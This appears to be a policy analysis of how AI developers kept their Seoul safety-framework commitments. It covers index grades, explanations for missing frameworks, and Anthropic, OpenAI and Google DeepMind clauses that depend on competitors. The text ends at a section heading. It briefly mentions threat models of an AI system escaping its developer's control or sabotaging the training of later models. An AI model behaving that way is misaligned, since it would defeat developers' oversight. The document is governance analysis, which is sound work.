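The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies, seven of which signed the Seoul commitments. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

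| Signatory | SaferAI score, 2025 frameworks | Future of Life Institute grade for frameworks, 2026 | Future of Life Institute overall grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | | |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | | |
| Amazon | 18% | | |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | | |
| Magic | 11% | | |
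| Naver | 10% | | |
| Cohere | 8% | | |
| Zhipu | | D− | D− |
| Mistral | | F | F |

The other two companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba Cloud received a D− overall and DeepSeek an F.

Both assessments rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but they aren't independent. The institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own experts did the grading. Its overall grades are also a fairly weak measure of how well companies kept their Seoul commitments, since frameworks make up only a sixth of each grade. The rest reflects matters such as military work and how models perform on safety tests.

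Zhipu received a D− for frameworks even though it had not published one, which the institute attributes largely to the Chinese regulations that Zhipu operates under. Mistral had no framework either and received an F.

The institute also has a well-known position on AI. When the index came out, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff," as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. A company that takes safety seriously but opposes such a ban would score lower on that indicator. Zhipu's chief executive is the only one of the nine companies' heads to have signed the statement, yet Zhipu still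 has no framework, so the indicator is weak evidence of whether a company keeps its promises.

The individual findings are more useful than the letter grades, because readers can check many of them against the companies' documents. For example, the experts criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause, and anyone can compare the old and new wording.

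It is harder to check whether companies do what their frameworks describe. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their policies into operation, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still doing so. Anthropic's status is based on its own answer to the survey, and the institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it.

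## Why were some safety frameworks late, thin or missing?

Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, only xAI was clearly late with its safety framework. METR counted no more frameworks in December 2025 than in March, so the companies that had none in March were not just slightly behind.

Missing frameworks were more common than late ones. Six companies published none, while IBM and Samsung published something narrower than they had promised. All the published frameworks are thin by SaferAI's standards, though some are much thinner than others.

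Frameworks may be late, thin or missing for different reasons. For example, a company could publish on time because writing a document takes little effort, but keep the wording vague so that the framework stays easy to follow. METR lists the companies without a framework but includes no explanations from them. Most explanations therefore have to be judged by whether they correctly predict which companies had late, thin or missing frameworks.

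### Did fear of rivals keep companies from publishing?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the most direct competitors, and all three had frameworks before they signed in Seoul. If fear of losing ground had held companies back, these three should have been among the last to publish. The forecaster Wildeford pointed out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that by the time of the summit in February 2025, every top company investing billions of dollars in AI had made a voluntary safety commitment. Most of the companies that published nothing were further behind.

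*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that the Seoul commitments drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Someone defending the competition account could therefore argue that the commitments were easy for these companies to keep. But that wouldn't explain why they had written frameworks earlier, when fewer of their rivals had one.

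A safety threshold doesn't slow a company down until one of its models gets close to it. A developer a year behind OpenAI could have copied OpenAI's thresholds and had plenty of warning, because OpenAI would have reached them first. Companies that are behind may have more reason to cut corners, as the weaker teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but that gives them little reason to delay setting thresholds.

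The absent companies might also have been waiting for others to go first, as in the assurance game, but that alone does not seem to explain their absence. By March 2025 twelve frameworks had been published, including those of all the leading American developers, yet none of the absent companies published one soon afterwards.

Competition could still explain why a company has no safety framework, even if the company doesn't fear being bound by one. A company struggling to keep up may assign every engineer it can to its next model and leave nobody to work on a framework.

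The signatories are also self-selected, because a company that badly feared limits could have refused to sign. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organizers approached several Chinese developers before the Seoul summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Singer does not think this necessarily means the others lacked interest. Still, if fear of rivals kept any company from signing, studying the twenty signatories would not reveal it.

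### Does competition explain vague wording better?

Competition doesn't predict which companies wrote the thinnest frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete about as directly as any two developers, have the highest scores in SaferAI's study. Cohere, Naver and Magic have the lowest, and none of them is a leading developer.

The collective action explanation is better at predicting which promises within a framework are weak. A company worried about its rivals should be willing to describe its tests but reluctant to commit firmly to when it would stop development. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The frameworks also tend to be unclear about who makes the final decision.

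Some companies mention the competition directly. Several measure a model's risk relative to what competitors' models already do. At the time of the Paris summit, Google's framework said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework promised some security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable." This wording is the best evidence for the competition explanation, because a company whose only problem was that the science is young would seem to have no need for it.

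Immature science, by contrast, should make frameworks vague wherever nobody knows how to measure the danger, and they are weak there. Most companies score near zero on searching for previously unknown risks. For the risk that an AI system escapes its developer's control, they typically describe research they hope to do instead of safeguards they will use.

But a company can name an executive in charge of risk without any scientific progress, and most frameworks don't mention one. Even Cohere, which has the lowest overall score, mentions a related role, as do G42 and Microsoft.

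Immature science doesn't seem to be the only obstacle. Frameworks should become more precise as the science improves, but SaferAI found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a company may discover that a threshold it set was impossible to measure. But SaferAI complains that companies often don't explain their changes, so outsiders can't tell which ones are justified.

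A framework might be thin because its main readers are inside the company. SaferAI suggests that current frameworks are more useful for managing a company's own risks than for holding the company to account. A company could keep detailed thresholds in internal documents and publish only an outline. An evaluator with confidential access could check for this by comparing the two.

Fear of legal liability would also lead a company to write "may" instead of "will," because a framework that requires nothing is hard to violate. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but the governor signed that law in September 2025, after most of the companies had chosen their wording. Company lawyers may have had older laws in mind, such as those against misleading customers or investors. If the new fines affect wording, frameworks revised since the law took effect in January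 2026 should be vaguer than the 2025 versions that SaferAI scored.

### Does xAI fit?

xAI looks like the best case for the competition account. It was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, it finished its framework late, and it softened several promises along the way. It also dropped its example thresholds for hacking a month after releasing Grok 4, which had exceeded them. A company that feared falling behind might well drop a limit just as it began to matter.

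However, xAI had said from the start that it would replace those examples. It also added its numerical limit on dangerous answers about biology and chemistry, which a company trying to avoid all constraints would probably not have done.

Competition is even less convincing as an explanation for the delay. By the time xAI missed its own deadline in May 2025, its main competitors had all published their frameworks, so xAI would not have been going first. A shortage of safety staff would explain the delay more simply, since a company with hardly anyone to do the work can miss a deadline without choosing to wait. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

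xAI chose how many safety staff to hire, and it may have hired few because it was in a hurry. The company's internal drafts would help show whether its leaders rejected strict thresholds proposed by staff as too slow, which would point more to competition, or whether nobody finished the thresholds, which would point more to a shortage of staff.

### No frontier model, or no one to write the framework

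The Seoul text covers only models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so a company that thinks it has no such model might conclude that it has nothing to publish. If so, the companies furthest behind would be the most likely to publish no framework, which is roughly what happened. The narrower documents from Samsung and IBM also fit this explanation.

Cohere and Naver published safety frameworks although neither was at the frontier. A company without a frontier model can write a short framework that states this and names the capabilities that would make it start testing. METR offers a draft, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for companies to adapt.

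Zhipu would have more trouble using this excuse than Inflection would. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its 2026 index partly by their rank on a public leaderboard of AI models, and it included Zhipu. It also included Mistral, though that may be partly because it wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

A shortage of staff does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Magic, a start-up, published a framework, while IBM and Samsung, two of the largest signatories, published only substitutes. Small companies could also borrow from earlier frameworks or get outside help, as G42 did.

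A shortage of specialist staff better explains why some frameworks were thin. A company can quickly copy another developer's capability threshold, but it needs specialists to design tests that show whether a model has crossed it. A company without those specialists may prefer not to promise any tests. Cohere and Naver set no capability thresholds.

### Open weights and Mistral's reply

Mistral releases many of its models as open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. Most of the safeguards in a typical framework, such as monitoring users and protecting the weights from theft, depend on the developer controlling access. Once a company releases the weights, it can do little of this, so its main safeguard against a dangerous model is not to release it. A threshold may therefore threaten Mistral's business more directly than OpenAI's.

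Mistral made a related argument when the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade in July 2026. The company told Axios that the institute's index penalizes open-source work, and that businesses using its models "can build in the specific safety controls their context requires." It added that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is also risky, and that open models allow independent scrutiny.

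Mistral said this in reply to the index. It did not offer it as a reason for missing the Seoul deadline, and it would be a weak one. A bank can add controls to a Mistral model, but a criminal who downloads the same model can leave them out. Only Mistral can decide whether to release the weights, and it cannot take them back afterwards. These are reasons to write a framework that focuses more than OpenAI's on what happens before release. Publishing the rules for such decisions would also help if the worry is that they are made behind closed doors.

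A business model based on open weights does not prevent a developer from publishing a safety framework. Meta was releasing its Llama models as open weights when it published a framework that limits what it may release.

Mistral may not believe the risks are serious. The Future of Life Institute says the company's leaders consistently downplay frontier risks and sometimes dismiss them. A company that thinks catastrophic risks are far-fetched has little reason to write a plan for them, whatever its rivals do. But that makes it harder to explain why Mistral signed the commitments, which are about those same risks.

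### The Chinese signatories

None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) has published a framework. This may be because they answer to their own government and see little need for a voluntary document as well.

China regulates AI models before release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that, since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to register the model and pass a security assessment. A national standard from April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk, including discrimination and unreliable service. But Zhang and colleagues find that these rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. A company could follow all of them without deciding when a model would be too dangerous to release.

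In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary AI Safety Commitments organized by a state-backed industry alliance. Singer finds strong similarities to the Seoul text, such as promises to search for severe threats and to be open about what models can do. The main difference is that the Chinese commitments do not focus on red lines, the points beyond which a company would have to act. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show it was embracing AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had left lasting damage.

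If Singer is right, the Chinese companies held back partly because of what their government wanted, not because each feared the others. The government may still have had a competitive motive, since it saw AI as a way to strengthen the economy.

Official attitudes have since become more favorable to this kind of planning. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, which can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing an AI model if crossed. The domestic commitments were updated the same month to include more careful assessment by companies of how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields." Chinese companies could therefore publish a framework without going against national policy, but the three Seoul signatories still did not.

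In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu had said it was developing a plan for existential risks, which are risks to humanity's survival. Six months later, Zhipu still had not published a framework, and the institute criticized it for "passive deference to regulation." That phrase is the institute's diagnosis, not Zhipu's explanation.

The effect of national rules is hard to separate from the other explanations, because all three companies also release open-weight models and were behind the leading American developers in 2025. Mistral, too, may have shown a framework only to its regulators.

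### Credit for signing, and nobody checking

A company that signed the Seoul commitments got favorable publicity at once and faced no penalty if it failed to meet them. When the Midas Project published its grades in February 2025, its program manager warned that companies could improve their reputations by making safety promises without keeping them.

The lack of a penalty can't by itself explain why twelve of the twenty companies delivered frameworks, because it applied to all of them. It fits MiniMax and 01.AI well, since they signed three days before the deadline and have published nothing. But NVIDIA signed on the same day and had a framework within weeks.

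Differences in scrutiny might explain why some companies' frameworks were late, thin or missing. Wildeford argues that commitments work only if people care enough to shame the companies that break them, and he thought hardly anyone seemed to care that Mistral had broken its promise. Journalists, researchers and customers follow OpenAI far more closely than 01.AI. The best-known companies were the most likely to publish, as we would expect if scrutiny matters.

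The Paris summit was the obvious occasion for that scrutiny, because the companies had promised to publish their frameworks before it. But France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus to investment and economic opportunity. The organizers left follow-up with the companies out of the program, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI. Companies presented their frameworks in hastily booked hotels elsewhere in Paris, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* Speakers at the main venue kept promoting Mistral and other French start-ups, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported. The French government had little reason to embarrass Mistral over its missing framework.

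These accounts come from people who wanted the summit to focus on safety, but the program did change. Anthropic's chief executive was also disappointed, calling the summit a "missed opportunity" (Euronews, 2025).

US policy was also changing, but this does not seem to explain the absences. On the summit's second day, Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety and criticized countries that wanted to impose burdensome regulations. A change in US policy should have made American companies the most likely to stay silent, yet nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs for the first time in the weeks after the new administration took office.

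The change in politics came too late to explain why companies had nothing ready by the deadline, unless they saw it coming. It better explains the lack of new frameworks afterwards, because once governments had stopped asking for them, a company that had missed the deadline had little to gain by publishing late.

### How companies kept their promises to the White House

An earlier set of promises helps show whether companies fell short because of something particular to safety frameworks. In 2023, fifteen companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and publish their models' limitations. None of the commitments required them to stop developing a model.

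Wang, Huang and colleagues measured compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a company that had kept a promise but published no evidence of it would still score zero.

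Companies scored 53 percent on average, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives. Companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. Some may have had good reason to keep their security measures secret, but for every indicator, at least one company had published something. Companies averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, even though a company benefits from publicizing such rewards.

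Companies fell well short even on promises they could have kept without slowing down. Ten of them also signed the Seoul commitments, and their records on the two sets of promises are similar.

| Company | Score on White House commitments, end of 2024 | SaferAI score for Seoul framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
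| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| IBM | 53% | No full framework |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| Inflection | 37% | No framework |

Inflection, which has the lowest White House score, is the only one of the ten companies that published nothing after Seoul. Of the eight that published a full framework, Cohere and NVIDIA are at the bottom of both lists, and OpenAI and Anthropic are at the top. This suggests that some lasting difference between the companies, such as their resources or how closely people watch them, matters more than fear of pause commitments. But both studies rely on public documents, so a company that publishes a lot tends to do well in both.

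The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that helps its members put such commitments into practice. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. All six also published Seoul frameworks, while only six of the other fourteen Seoul signatories did. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or companies that already took safety more seriously may have been more likely to join.

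Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before Wang and colleagues scored them. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a company may have scored high mainly because it promised what it was already doing. The study has no scores from before the companies signed, so it doesn't measure how much the promises changed their behavior.

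### What twenty companies can and cannot show

Competition does not always stop a company from publishing a safety framework before its rivals, as Anthropic's early framework shows. Releasing open weights does not rule out publishing a framework either, as Meta's shows.

Twenty companies are too few to show how much each cause contributed. For example, all three Chinese signatories were among the eight companies that did not publish. If chance alone had decided which twelve published, there would have been about a 5 percent chance of this. But with nine explanations to test, the chance of finding at least one pattern that strong by luck is about 37 percent, assuming the tests are independent.

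The causes also overlap. Mistral releases open weights, trailed the leading developers, has leaders who play down the risks, and had the support of the summit's host. Any one of these might have been enough on its own. No other signatory shares all but one of them, so there is no good comparison for isolating the effect of a single cause.

We could learn more from the people who worked on the frameworks than from another ranking of the same twenty companies. They would know whether a threshold was dropped because a scientist thought it meaningless, a lawyer thought it risky or an executive thought it would help a competitor. Employees of the companies that published nothing would know whether anyone had started writing a framework.

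## Why do developers make their limits depend on what competitors do?

Several leading developers have safety frameworks with clauses that depend on what competitors do. Some clauses let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival is careless, while others require it to strengthen them if its rivals are careful. A company that fears falling behind might want either kind, but they have very different effects on the total danger.

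### How Anthropic's exception grew

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It also said it would judge each model against a world without other advanced AI, so that a competitor's dangerous chatbot could not make Anthropic's look safer. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom." If other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

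Anthropic's policy had one exception, for an "extreme emergency." For example, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely soon unless someone stopped it, and if AI would be useful in stopping it. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund quote this example in their analysis of the policy's history for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policies with government guidance, called this a narrow case. An ordinary competitor with somewhat weaker safeguards would not have triggered the exception.

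The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception beyond bad actors. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the danger in that situation. It said that if it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to act.

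A footnote in Anthropic's policy let the company lower the standard for adequate protection. Readers could easily have missed it, because it was attached to a sentence about how the board approves changes to the policy. Under the much stricter main text, if Anthropic could not protect a model adequately even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would pause training on anything equally capable until its security was good enough. Williams and Freund point out that the footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

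### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, six months after Anthropic's footnote. It may have taken the idea from Anthropic, since it notes that some of its new internal reports parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy.

OpenAI's clause applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a system at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of risk, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

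These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were in 2024. OpenAI cannot act on a prediction that a rival is about to cross a threshold, and it cannot lower its safeguards to the rival's level. The main weakness is that the conditions don't quantify "meaningfully."

When OpenAI's internal advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, the same framework has it always consider the "baseline risk from other deployments," meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The special conditions in OpenAI's marginal risk clause do not apply to this judgment, so a rival's carelessness could affect a decision even if OpenAI never invokes that clause. Rivals' conduct could not change the threshold for help with biological weapons, however, because OpenAI measures such help against the tools available in 2021.

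Fortune (2025) reported that the clause about competitors drew criticism when the framework came out, and OpenAI may soon change the clause. In May 2026, the company said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework after determining that an upcoming system might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity.

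Google DeepMind considers its competitors as part of its ordinary risk assessment. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that certain safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." Before releasing a model that could help someone carry out an attack, the company considers what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. If similar models have few safeguards, it reasons that the marginal risk of its own release "is likely low." It can also judge its protection of model weights adequate if that protection matches the security of other models with similar capabilities.

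These passages do not require Google DeepMind to announce that a rival's weak safeguards affected its decision, or to stay ahead of that rival. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online analysis, criticizes the framework more broadly for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

The Future of Life Institute lists Meta among four companies that weakened or dropped pledges to pause. It says that some of the four cited conditions about competitors, but does not say in that finding whether Meta did.

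### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Before version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to keep the danger from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the combined danger from all developers, and describes version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem.

In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The table summarizes both for each threshold, using the wording of version 3.4.

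| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current safeguards | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to make novel weapons | Extend safeguards at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make a similar argument that covers well-resourced attackers |
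| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, keep detailed records of AI development, test its models' alignment and get an outside review | Make a strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, malicious employees, and AI systems with dangerous goals |

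Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for the first and third thresholds but doesn't guarantee it. The gap is wider for the other thresholds, novel weapons and automated research. Their recommendations would probably require what the research organization RAND calls Security Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic used to present this kind of security as its own future commitment.

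Version 3.0 also drops the public commitment from version 2.2, in which Anthropic implied that it would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund say it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

Anthropic also dropped a narrower promise in Version 3.0. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has no threshold at that level. Its next threshold for AI research is higher, and Anthropic only recommends that developers give such an explanation when they reach it.

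Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had. The new policy is firmer in one respect, because the company now commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. The 2024 footnote would have let the company lower them.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic might pause even when no commitment required it to. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, the power to request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a report.

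Anthropic also kept changing its definition of automated research. That definition determines which models count as "highly capable," and two of the company's three commitments about competitors apply only to those models. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration seems likely.

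Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding test. In an example from Anthropic, developers normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year by using three times as much computing power and making their methods three times as efficient. At double speed, the yearly gain would be 81-fold. Anthropic also says the test is not met if overall progress is steady, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. A company could therefore automate much of its research before its models met the test.

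### The three scenarios

Appendix A of version 3.4 describes three situations in which competitors' behavior creates an obligation for Anthropic.

In the first case, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company six months ahead might therefore spend most of that time on safety, but it could resume development and deployment once a rival had nearly caught up, even if the safety work was unfinished.

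In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that its risks are contained. Anthropic must at least match those competitors' overall level of protection and delay its models until it can. If even one of these competitors is careless, this obligation does not apply.

Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard at comparable cost comes from the third scenario, the only one that does not require a highly capable model. Anthropic does not necessarily have to delay anything in the meantime.

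The scenarios in Appendix A don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. In such a race, Anthropic would still have to maintain its existing protections and publish its Risk Reports, but the appendix would not require it to wait. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but competitors can't rely on this because it doesn't commit the company to pausing.

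### Why Anthropic's leaders gave up the unilateral promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." This is the familiar argument that a company that stops alone falls behind while the danger remains.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says the biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. He argues, among other things, that the old policy discouraged honesty. If a model crossed a high threshold, Anthropic would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or even stop, so it had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. That could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk. If crossing a threshold only requires publishing a report, the company loses less by admitting it.

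Anthropic's record gives this argument only limited support. In 2025 the company was unsure whether a model had crossed its threshold for weapons, and it activated stronger safeguards anyway. But those safeguards were manageable, and the company would have been more tempted to use the uncertainty as an excuse if the alternative had been a long pause.

The new policy may make it easier for Anthropic to judge its own models honestly, but it creates a similar incentive problem when Anthropic judges its rivals. Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it concludes that it is well ahead or that all its competitors are careful, so it now has a reason to doubt both.

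Karnofsky also worries that some of the stronger safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. According to a RAND report that Anthropic quotes, RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

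This is a good reason not to promise the highest security level by a fixed date, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because a company that cannot build a safeguard can still decline to build the model that needs it. To justify going ahead, Anthropic also has to show that stopping would do more harm than good, which depends on what its competitors would do.

### What the critics say

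Many people were angry because they had thought the old promise was binding. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave this impression despite the policy's exception and failed to correct it. Defenders can reply that the exception had been public since 2023, but if the company knew that people were misreading its policy, it could easily have put the exception in the main text.

Critics also worry that governments will feel less pressure to act. If a leading company stopped work because it judged its own model too dangerous, officials would have to take notice. Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if Anthropic called the risks unacceptable in it but said it would continue anyway. Anthropic hopes that publicizing the gaps between its own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry will improve policy. A pause would probably be more persuasive,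 although Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

They also argue that if the company believes it faces a collective action problem, by its own reasoning it should push harder for regulation. Karnofsky had written that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely." That may be true, but it does not excuse a company that could make regulation more likely by campaigning for it.

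Other developers could use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding Risk Reports or anything similar. But some of the weakening came before it. Google's framework mentioned dependence on its competitors in February 2025, and OpenAI had its marginal risk clause by that April. If Anthropic influenced them, its 2024 footnote is a more likely cause than the rewrite.

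The Future of Life Institute found in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines. Its expert reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change.

This finding groups changes of very different sizes. Anthropic deleted the statement that implied a pause. OpenAI's framework still says it will halt development at its Critical thresholds until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the marginal risk clause could let it lower what counts as adequate. A broken promise and a promise with a new exception have different implications for how far to trust a company.

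Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but by its own account this would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, but this would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency. They prefer the last option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

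They also value the new Risk Reports, which explain Anthropic's decisions to proceed, but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. After their analysis appeared, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews, which partly addresses this concern.

Williams and Freund's comparison leaves out some middle options, such as promising to pause for up to three months. A limited pause would have been less burdensome for Anthropic than an open-ended one, and outsiders could have checked whether it happened. Williams and Freund suggest some smaller unilateral commitments themselves, including minimum spending on the company's safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Such measures would not have required Anthropic to know anything about its competitors.

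### Matching a rival's safeguards or its carelessness

All these clauses refer to competitors, but some require a company to match its rivals' safeguards, while others let it relax its safeguards if a rival has relaxed its own.

| Clause | What the competitor does | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Acts so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely soon | May loosen its restrictions |
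| Anthropic, 2024 | Passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but not to the competitor's level |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Offers a similar model with few safeguards | May judge that its own release adds little risk |
| Anthropic, 2026, first scenario | Is far behind | Must wait until it can argue that the risk is contained |
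| Anthropic, 2026, second scenario | Has strong safeguards, as do all other competitors at that level | Must match them before going ahead |
| Anthropic, 2026, third scenario | Has a better safeguard at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it |

If five companies all promise to match any better safeguard they can afford, the others follow when one improves, and none has a reason to weaken its own safeguards. If they instead reserve the right to relax their safeguards whenever a competitor is careless, the least careful company can lead all the others to weaken theirs.

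OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the other developer only slightly limits how far it can loosen its safeguards. Suppose it blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a competitor blocks 70. OpenAI could drop to 80 and still be more protective, while answering 20 dangerous requests instead of one. Only its other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, could rule this out.

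Still, permission to relax can have a legitimate purpose. In the earlier two-developer game, a promise to hold back only if the rival does works because the rival knows it will lose its advantage if it races. But the threat deters only a rival that cares about losing that advantage. A company that has already decided to sell an unprotected model might not mind if OpenAI weakens its safeguards too, especially if strict safeguards had been driving frustrated customers to that company.

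### How small additions become a large risk

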